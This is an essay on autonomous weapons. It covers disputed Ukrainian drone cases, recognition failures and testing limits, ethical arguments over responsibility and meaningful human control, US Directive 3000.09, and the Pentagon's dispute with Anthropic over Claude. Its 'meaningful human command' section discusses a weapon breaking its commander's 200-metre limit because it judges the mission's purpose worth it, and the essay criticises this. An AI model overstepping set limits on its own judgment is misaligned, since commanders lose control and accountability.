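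In a disputed case from Ukraine, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in June 2026 that ten drones in "Terminator mode" had cut their links near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially has no weapons that select and attack targets on their own. But Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested full autonomy, which makes the story more believable. The evidence for the deaths is weaker because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy's side inferred them from what piloted drones saw afterwards. Footage taken later cannot establish which weapon killed someone,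 especially in a town under constant attack.

A newer Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, attacks Russian supply trucks, often more than 80 kilometres behind the front. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can select a truck or armoured vehicle without a connection to its pilot. But his colleague Kateryna Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was still missing from the battlefield. Videos of strikes cannot settle whether the Hornet selects its own targets, because the pilot may have been choosing the target while the drone was still sending pictures, and there may be no video of strikes made after it stopped.

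That problem affects every such case, because a drone without a link to its pilot leaves no operator's log and often no recording. The best evidence would be an intact computer that independent engineers could test on new pictures to see what it selects and what it ignores. Such a test might be possible with the drones from Zaporizhzhia, since officials say that some landed without exploding and that they were able to read the files. It would be harder with Ukrainian drones. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its software to stop Russia from copying it, and the encryption would also keep investigators out.

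### What the software gets wrong

Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists these decoys among the hardest problems for recognition software, but also reports that AI can spot decoys that fool people. Both may be true, because software trained on last month's decoys may fail on this month's. Hitting an inflatable tank matters less than other mistakes, because it wastes a few hundred dollars and probably harms nobody.

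Fog, rain, snow and darkness all make cameras less reliable. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures can also go off course when snow or shelling has changed the landscape. The enemy can also disguise targets. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Stepanenko said, the Russians repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so that they would look less like the images stored on the drones.

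Distance makes all this worse. Suppose a cheap camera spreads 640 pixels across a 60-degree view. A six-metre truck seen from the side is then about 11 pixels long at 300 metres and three at a kilometre. A person at 300 metres is about one pixel wide. A zoom lens or a sharper sensor helps, but good optics are expensive, especially thermal ones, and the drone destroys them when it explodes.

An attack can be wrong even when the software recognises the object correctly. ZIR's model can identify infantry, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. Soldiers on both sides travel to the front in civilian vehicles, so the label "minivan" is accurate whether the van is carrying ammunition or a family. Calibre Defence thinks drones would struggle to target such vehicles unless they detected uniformed soldiers getting in. A pilot who has watched soldiers load a van for ten minutes knows that soldiers are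 using it, which a picture of the van alone would not show.

Designers can raise the confidence score the software must reach before it attacks. It would then hit fewer wrong objects but miss more real targets, which is hard to accept for a unit that measures success in destroyed vehicles. A higher required score would not protect the family in the van, because the software would correctly identify the van with a high score.

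Terminal guidance reduces this risk because a pilot looks at the target before locking on, but some risk remains. If the targeted truck drives behind trees and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the wrong truck, and the pilot cannot correct it without a link to the drone.

### From the test range to the front

A test often covers only part of an attack. A company might truthfully say that its drone hits 90 percent of the trucks it locks on to. In combat, perhaps 80 percent of drones survive the flight, 60 percent of those find a target, and the software locks on correctly for 80 percent of those. These figures are invented but not unreasonable. Combined with the company's 90 percent hit rate, they mean that about 35 percent of the drones launched would hit a target.

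The enemy also responds to a weapon once it appears. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. The drone met those requirements, but in Ukraine Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range, and its reputation suffered. Over the next two years, the company visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a replacement that could switch frequencies.

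The training data can be just as unrealistic. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the software of the drone that killed Bubynets had learned to track its targets in virtual reality. The virtual training may have had nothing to do with the crash, but a simulation's accuracy is limited by what its designers know about the walls, wires and people on a real street.

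Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. A drone that hits 18 of 20 targets has a 90 percent success rate in the test, but its true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Rare mistakes are even harder to rule out. If testers sent drones past civilian cars 300 times and the software never attacked one, the true rate of such attacks could still be as high as one in 100. At that rate, an army whose drones passed 100,000 civilian cars could attack up to 1,000 of them, even if the roads and weather were the same as in the test.

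## The proposal to ban weapons that choose their own targets

Many supporters of a ban think a person should decide on every killing. Better testing might reduce the number of civilian cars that drones attack by mistake, but these supporters would object even to a drone that never made this mistake. Others want a ban because they doubt the machines will ever be reliable enough, or because they fear that reliable ones would make war too easy.

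In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about 1,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" (quoted in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*). A ban on offensive weapons would still allow the guns that defend ships against missiles. In 2016 Human Rights Watch asked for a stricter rule, under which people would have to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". The operator in the cellar could still approve each of the roadside gun's attacks, but her commander could not switch it on at dusk and leave it to fire by itself. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) objects that this rule would also outlaw missile defences that armies already use.

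### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not made an error. It knows that they want to surrender, but it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants to frighten the soldiers looking on. A pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks whom a court should try instead, and concludes that there is nobody. His argument has four premises:

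1. An army may use a type of weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A commander cannot fairly answer for the choices of a weapon that really makes its own decisions.
3. Its programmers cannot fairly answer for them either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.

It follows that armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise mainly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. A further, practical reason is that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

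Armies would prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow agrees that this works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the aircraft in his example had its orders and chose to kill the prisoners for its own reasons. He argues that the more a machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer who sent it.

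Programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also do things that its makers could neither predict nor prevent. Sparrow compares these makers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blaming someone makes sense only if they can be punished, and that punishment must make them suffer in a way other people could pity. Destroying a robot would not satisfy a grieving family. A robot that could truly suffer would count morally as a person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this part of the argument, but the question hardly applies to the drones now in use.

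Wood replies that no existing weapon resembles Sparrow's aircraft. He argues that weapons carry out processes within limits that people have set and do not decide anything, so responsibility lies with the people who set the limits and launched the weapon. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. If it still hits a bulldozer, she has taken a known risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, and she has to answer for whether that risk was reasonable. In an earlier article, Wood (2024) wrote that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for what follows.

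The two philosophers disagree less about current weapons than this suggests. Sparrow accepted in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and Wood rules out weapons that continue to learn in the field, which worry Sparrow most. They do disagree about Sparrow's comparison of such machines to child soldiers. Wood objects that children are too unpredictable, but this misses Sparrow's point, which is that the child makes the decision and is too young to take the blame for it. Sparrow says explicitly that unpredictability is not the main problem, since a child assassin might kill the right person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

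People leave responsibility gaps too. Nobody faced discipline for the death of Lieutenant White, and a soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake has usually committed no war crime. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. A fair test would therefore compare how often nobody is held responsible for a death when autonomous weapons are used and when they are not.

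Scholars have proposed several ways to close the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, considers existing legal doctrines. One is command responsibility, under which a court can convict a commander who should have known that subordinates were about to commit crimes and did nothing to stop them. It fits robots badly because robots don't commit crimes. According to Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would require somebody to accept responsibility in advance for what the weapon might unexpectedly do. The victims' families would then know who was responsible, but the volunteer would have no more control over the weapon than before, and a junior officer might find it hard to refuse the role.

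*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that machines could make it easier to hold commanders to account. People decide under stress and remember badly, whereas software can record what information it had and which options it rejected. Such records would help with a ship's missile defences, but less with a small attack drone, which usually destroys its records along with the target.

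### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made a different argument, that killing someone respects their dignity only if a person has considered whether to take that particular life. An autonomous weapon kills when sensor readings match a profile, without anyone considering this. In their view, it therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, even enemy soldiers whom the law allows it to attack. Asaro therefore wants an operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, in a phrase quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

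The obvious reply is that ordinary weapons do no better. An artillery crew, for example, fires at a map reference without seeing the people it kills. Sparrow (2016) developed his own argument about respect in *Robots and respect*. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Leveringhaus, in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that some of the leading objections to autonomous weapons apply to established ones, although he thinks the unpredictability of autonomous weapons is a real problem for now.

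A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the artillery commander at least decided that the people at that map reference should die. That may be true, but many commanders know very little about those people. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was a person deciding close to the time of the attack, and it is hard to see what dignity he gave the men on the list. If dignity requires real thought about each target, much of modern war fails that standard along with the robots, but a standard that requires only that someone press a button would not protect anyone.

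Supporters of the dignity argument should also acknowledge that following it could lead to more civilian deaths. If a machine would wrongly kill one civilian in a village where soldiers would wrongly kill two, anyone who insists on soldiers for the sake of dignity has to justify the additional death to that victim's family. Some people would still insist on soldiers, just as many would refuse to let a computer sentence a prisoner even if it made fewer mistakes than a judge.

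### Proportionality

Critics such as Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, doubt that machines can obey the law. They argue that the duty of proportionality requires a judgement about each situation that no machine can make, so a machine that starts attacks by itself will start some that are unlawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the critics are probably right about current systems.

The best reply is that the commander, rather than the machine, can make the judgement beforehand and turn it into a simple instruction, such as to attack a tank only if nobody else is within 50 metres. The weapon then only has to detect people. This is still difficult, but engineers can test it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* adds that critics treat reliability as a simple measure, but a weapon that often confuses tanks with bulldozers may be quite reliable in a desert without bulldozers.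 Wood also points out that a weapon may be more ethical if it strikes less reliably because its designers made it hold back near civilians.

This works well for short attacks far from civilians, but less well as time passes. At dusk a tank may be about to cut off a retreating battalion, and destroying the tank might justify a serious risk to a family in the next house. By three in the morning the battalion has escaped and the tank has run out of fuel. An attack would now put the family at the same risk for almost no military gain, but the weapon still has its instruction from dusk. An army can avoid the problem by letting the weapon run for only a few minutes, or by forbidding any attack expected to harm civilians, which would rule out many lawful targets.

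People also replace judgement with fixed numbers, as the Israeli army reportedly did for strikes on junior militants. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have changed this.

### Wars that cost less to start

One of the main objections to autonomous weapons listed in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is that they make wars or killings more likely. The reasoning is that governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers may die, and because they need many people willing to fight. Cheap autonomous weapons weaken both restraints, so governments and armed groups will use force more often.

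The point about casualties is the weaker half of this argument. Remotely operated robots, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover, spare the attacker's soldiers too. Cheap robots can also help a country with too few soldiers defend itself, as they have in Ukraine, and an aggressor that expects such a defence may decide not to invade.

A better reason to worry about autonomy in particular is that it reduces the need for willing people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a person can control only one drone at a time and may refuse an unethical order. An attack by 1,000 piloted drones takes about 1,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse, desert or talk to a journalist. If the drones choose their own targets, ten people might be able to launch all of them. A dictator who wanted to fire on a crowd would then need the loyalty of ten people rather than a regiment. No one knows how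 much autonomous weapons would increase the number of wars, because there has not yet been a long period in which some countries had them and others did not.

### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Sharkey. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he observed that soldiers commit crimes partly out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge, and that they sometimes shoot too early to save themselves. Robots have no such emotions and can wait to fire because they don't need to protect themselves. If engineers can also build the rules of war into them, Arkin argued, robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, even if imperfectly. It might then be wrong not to use them.

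Waiting before firing has a real benefit, but it does not require an autonomous weapon, because remote operators are in no danger either. An army can therefore remove fear from the decision to fire by having soldiers make it from a safe distance. Remote operators may still feel anger, so part of Arkin's case holds.

Feelings also prevent some crimes. A soldier may spare an enemy out of pity or refuse to shoot at civilians, but a robot without fear or anger has no pity either. If its owners want a massacre, it will carry one out. Arkin's robot obeys the law only if its programmers want it to.

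A robot that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still cause more deaths if it is cheap enough to use more often. Suppose soldiers attack 100 times and wrongly kill civilians in two of those attacks. A robot makes that mistake half as often, but the army attacks 300 times with it because it is cheap and puts no soldiers at risk. Civilians are then wrongly killed in three attacks. The robot would do better in a trial that compared only error rates, so a proper test of Arkin's claim would also have to count the extra attacks the army made because it had the robot.

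### Existing law and the pressure of speed

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, argued that a ban is unnecessary because the law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a lawful target, as well as unlawful attacks with any weapon. Some autonomous weapons can be aimed lawfully, for example at warships on the open sea. In his view, a ban would only take away these useful, legal weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they use it.

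Anti-personnel mines show that general rules are not always enough, since those rules protected civilians from mines so poorly that most states agreed to a specific ban. General rules leave each army to judge its own weapons, often in secret. They also do not settle how long before a strike a commander may make the required judgements. Schmitt may be right that careful armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully under existing law, but a clearer rule is mainly useful against less careful armies, which might not. However, a ban would be harder to check than the ban on mines, because an inspector can recognise a mine but cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for human approval.

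Other opponents of a ban say that no state can be expected to obey it, because an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. They argue that combat is becoming too fast for people to follow, and that enemies will jam the links through which people give approval. Sparrow opposes the weapons, but he too expected that once one country could field weapons without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

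The strength of this argument depends on the target. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and if twenty arrive together nobody can approve each shot. A ban could make an exception for defences against such attacks. The argument is weaker for a dugout, which does not move, and for the men on Lavender's list, most of whom were at home. For small drones, jamming is a better argument for autonomy than speed, but terminal guidance often overcomes jamming while the pilot still chooses the target. Full autonomy helps an army most when it has to search for moving targets deep inside a jammed area. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest that some armies want this advantage, but such searches are a much smaller part of war than the general claim implies.

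The claim also does not show that everyone gains from removing the human check. If both sides remove it, neither gains an advantage, and both lose the person who might have noticed a mistake. Governments make arms-control treaties for situations like this. A treaty would work only if each side could tell whether the other was cheating, so the difficulty of inspecting software is a stronger argument against a ban than speed is.

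### Meaningful human control, applied to one strike

Meaningful human control is a middle position that allows machines to do much of the work as long as people keep the kind of control that makes them responsible for the result. Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 without saying in much detail what it required. Asaro's version requires a person to decide on each attack. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) would prohibit weapons that nobody supervises but permit some that have a person on the loop. The lawyer Mark Roorda thinks NATO's normal procedures for planning attacks can provide enough control, even if nobody is involved in the final stage.

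Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, based their account on theories of free will. It has two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that the weapon's actions lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

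A system can get the right result without tracking the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was actually detecting snow. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. To find out whether a system tracks something, one has to ask what it would have done if the facts had been different.

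Suppose a captain uses Wood's anti-tank weapon after scouts see four enemy tanks enter an area two kilometres square. At two in the morning she launches it to search the area for an hour, with no radio link. She wants to destroy the tanks without harming civilians. At 2.40 the weapon detects a heavy tracked vehicle with a powerful engine and destroys it. The vehicle is a bulldozer whose driver was clearing a collapsed house to reach the people underneath.

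The weapon did not track the captain's reasons, because she had a strong reason to spare bulldozers and it would have attacked any it found. It would have had the same fault if it had encountered a tank first, but nobody would have noticed. Engineers could add a camera that recognises a bulldozer's blade, or the captain could use the weapon only where there are no bulldozers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this second kind of solution, and give the example of keeping self-driving cars in separate lanes if they cannot cope with cyclists.

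Whether the strike can be traced to someone depends on what the captain and the engineers knew.

| | What they knew | Does the strike trace to someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful captain | She knew the weapon could hit bulldozers, looked for signs of civilians and found none | Yes, to her, though she may have done nothing wrong |
| Reckless captain | She knew the weapon could hit bulldozers and had heard that rescuers were digging in the area | Yes, to her, and she is to blame |
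| Misinformed captain | She thought it attacked only tanks. The engineers knew better, but thought that its use was her responsibility | No |

The misinformed captain accepts responsibility without understanding the weapon, and the engineers who do understand it don't feel responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a case like this arguably leaves a responsibility gap, although nobody intended any harm. Sparrow would blame the engineers if they had hidden the flaw, but it is harder to blame them if they described it deep in a long manual.

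They would say that the weapon is under meaningful human control even when a captain deliberately uses it unlawfully, because it does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. A killing can be wrong even when control in this sense makes somebody responsible for it, so a treaty that required only meaningful human control would still need the ordinary law of war.

Wood objects to the tracking condition. An owner controls his thermostat even though it has no information about why he wants a warm room, and no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons. A man who fires a rifle into the air is using it criminally, but he still controls it. To Wood, control means that people set the rules the weapon follows and know enough to foresee roughly what it will do. In practice his view is close to the tracing condition, because he also insists that the user be competent. He is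 more worried about software that recommends targets, because people can stop thinking and just follow its recommendations. By his standard, the captain who understands her weapon has more control than the Israeli officer with a list, even though the officer is in the loop and she is not.

It would be hard for commanders to use such a weapon competently. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the international tribunal for Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider first, including the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators were trained. Patriot crews could not do much of this with a system their army had owned for years. Some gaps would be easy to close, however. If the captain had to sign a one-page list of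 the weapon's known mistakes before each launch, the person who felt responsible would also know about those mistakes, including the ones involving bulldozers.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues argued in 2026 that armies should aim for meaningful human command instead. They see little sense in building an autonomous machine and then requiring someone to watch over everything it does. A constant link also gives the enemy something to jam. Western armies already delegate decisions through mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, and lets them work out how. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat machines in a similar way. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt. In Devitt's somewhat different version, people would specify in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, much as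 patients leave instructions for their medical care.

Their main example is an imaginary evacuation. A commander orders a ground robot to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital and to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey, the robot must report with a recommendation. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The robot sends a message asking for guidance, but it does not get through. The robot takes the detour because the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier. When the message arrives, the commander approves.

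Most people would want a robot ambulance to do this, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose the captain had told her anti-tank weapon not to attack within 200 metres of a house. It finds a tracked vehicle 186 metres from one and has no link to her. If it reasons like the ambulance, it attacks, because the purpose of the mission is to destroy tanks. A commander can review a detour afterwards, but if the vehicle was a bulldozer, a review after the strike would be too late to save its driver.

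It would also be difficult to say who should answer for his death. Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is any gap in accountability, since a chain of people always decides to deploy the weapon, and they hold the military unit accountable. But criminal courts try individuals. The captain can say that she forbade the attack, and the engineers can say that the army asked for a machine with initiative. If she had sent a lieutenant who broke the limit, he would have to answer for it himself. Mission command works with people partly because subordinates who receive more freedom also take on more responsibility, which a robot cannot do.

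Hepworth and colleagues also want machines that can split up a mission and delegate the parts to other machines. The captain might then give an order to one machine and have to answer for a strike by a fourth she had never heard of. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers may misread such machines, and imagine a supply vehicle that seems to favour one sergeant because of a quirk in its programming. A crew that believes its weapon has preferences may also find it natural to say that the weapon chose the target, and stop asking who allowed it to.

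Human command can keep someone answerable if the machine is never allowed to break certain limits. The weapon would have to hold its fire outside the permitted area, time and type of target, even if that harmed the mission, and pass the same limits on to every machine it directed. The Pentagon's directive already moves towards this with its rule on breaking off attacks. The captain would answer for the limits she chose, and the engineers for a weapon that broke them. The weapon could still find a better route on its own. This approach, which is close to Wood's position, gives up some of the flexibility that makes mission command attractive, but only in decisions about whom to attack.

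### Which disagreements are about facts

An imagined trial helps separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. If a long and honest trial showed that an autonomous weapon wrongly killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would have, even counting the attacks the army made because the weapon was cheap, Arkin would have won his argument and most of the worry about proportionality would disappear. Asaro and Heyns could accept this result and still object, as could Sparrow unless someone could fairly be held responsible for the remaining deaths.

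| Disagreement | About | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do autonomous weapons break the law less often than soldiers? | Facts | Comparisons on similar missions, including how many attacks each side makes |
| Do armies lose if they wait for approval? | Facts | Records of how much time crews had and how often a link failed before they could choose a target |
| Do cheap autonomous weapons cause more wars? | Facts | Decades of experience, which would come too late for a ban |
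| Do commanders understand the weapons they launch? | Facts | Tests in which they predict what a weapon will attack |
| Is existing law enough? | Both | Evidence of how armies behave, and a view of how much to trust them |
| Is it fair to punish an officer for a risk she accepted but could not control? | Values | No measurement |
| Must a person consider each killing, even if more civilians die as a result? | Values | No measurement |

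Governments also have to rely on their values, because they must decide before they have the evidence. People who fear a massacre by ten people with 1,000 drones will want a ban until the weapons are proven safe, while those who fear losing a war to a country that ignored the ban will want proof of harm first. People with opposing values can still agree on some rules. Wood defends fully autonomous weapons and Sparrow wants to keep them out of war, but neither would use a weapon that keeps learning whom to attack after its commander has deployed it.

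## American rules on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States allows its armed forces to build and use autonomous weapons. Its main rules for them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. In early 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, fell out with the AI company Anthropic over whether a supplier could set stricter limits than the law does. The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether it could do so.

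### What the directive requires

Just before the 2023 version of the directive came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. The directive tells designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define which levels are appropriate. Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 version kept the phrase without clarifying it. CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2023 that changing the phrase would have been significant because American diplomats rely on it at the United Nations.

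The vague wording lets one standard cover both a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that hunts tanks for an hour. It also makes the standard hard to violate, because a commander may exercise enough judgment to meet it by deciding to switch on a roadside gun at dusk.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. The first review covers the weapon's design, including how it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and the plans for testing it. By the second review, testers must have measured its performance under realistic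 conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the military later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, the weapon needs both approvals again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that attack only equipment, not people, if they defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks or protect deployed drones. The last exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as jammers, that act against equipment.

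| How the gun operates | Pentagon category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves each attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| It fires at people on the road unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The commander switches it on at dusk and nobody supervises it | Autonomous | Yes |

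A weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review only if the military intends to use it in that mode. A drone like the Altius might therefore not need the review if the military planned to have an operator choose its targets. Under the directive, commanders would still need the three officials' approval to use it autonomously.

Every weapon the directive covers must be tested, whether or not it needs the senior review. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and check after software changes that the safety features still work. This would catch some of the problems drones had in Ukraine, where jamming was much heavier than their designers expected. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the risk of unintended attacks to be at "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and has the under secretary for research and engineering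 oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing duties or the human-judgment standard. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to publish it. Legislative text recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and the expected duration.

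A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

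### Anthropic's two conditions

The directive would cover a weapon that used a language model to choose its targets, but not the model by itself. Anthropic limited the military use of its model, Claude, through its contracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the agreed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

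In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

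On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

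Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, saying the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

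The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, when Anthropic received notice of it, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Meanwhile, American forces were using Claude, through Maven, to help find targets in Iran.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems because of the risk of sabotage by an "adversary". The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law in San Francisco and the designation under the second in the federal appeals court in Washington.

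Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

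That left trust as the only reason specific to Anthropic. The memorandum tied the loss of trust largely to the company's public statements, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic told Axios that it was pleased with the ruling and remained focused on working productively with the government (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

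The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

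On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The two rulings apply different laws, so one designation could be upheld and the other struck down, but the judges also disagreed about whether the government had acted constitutionally.

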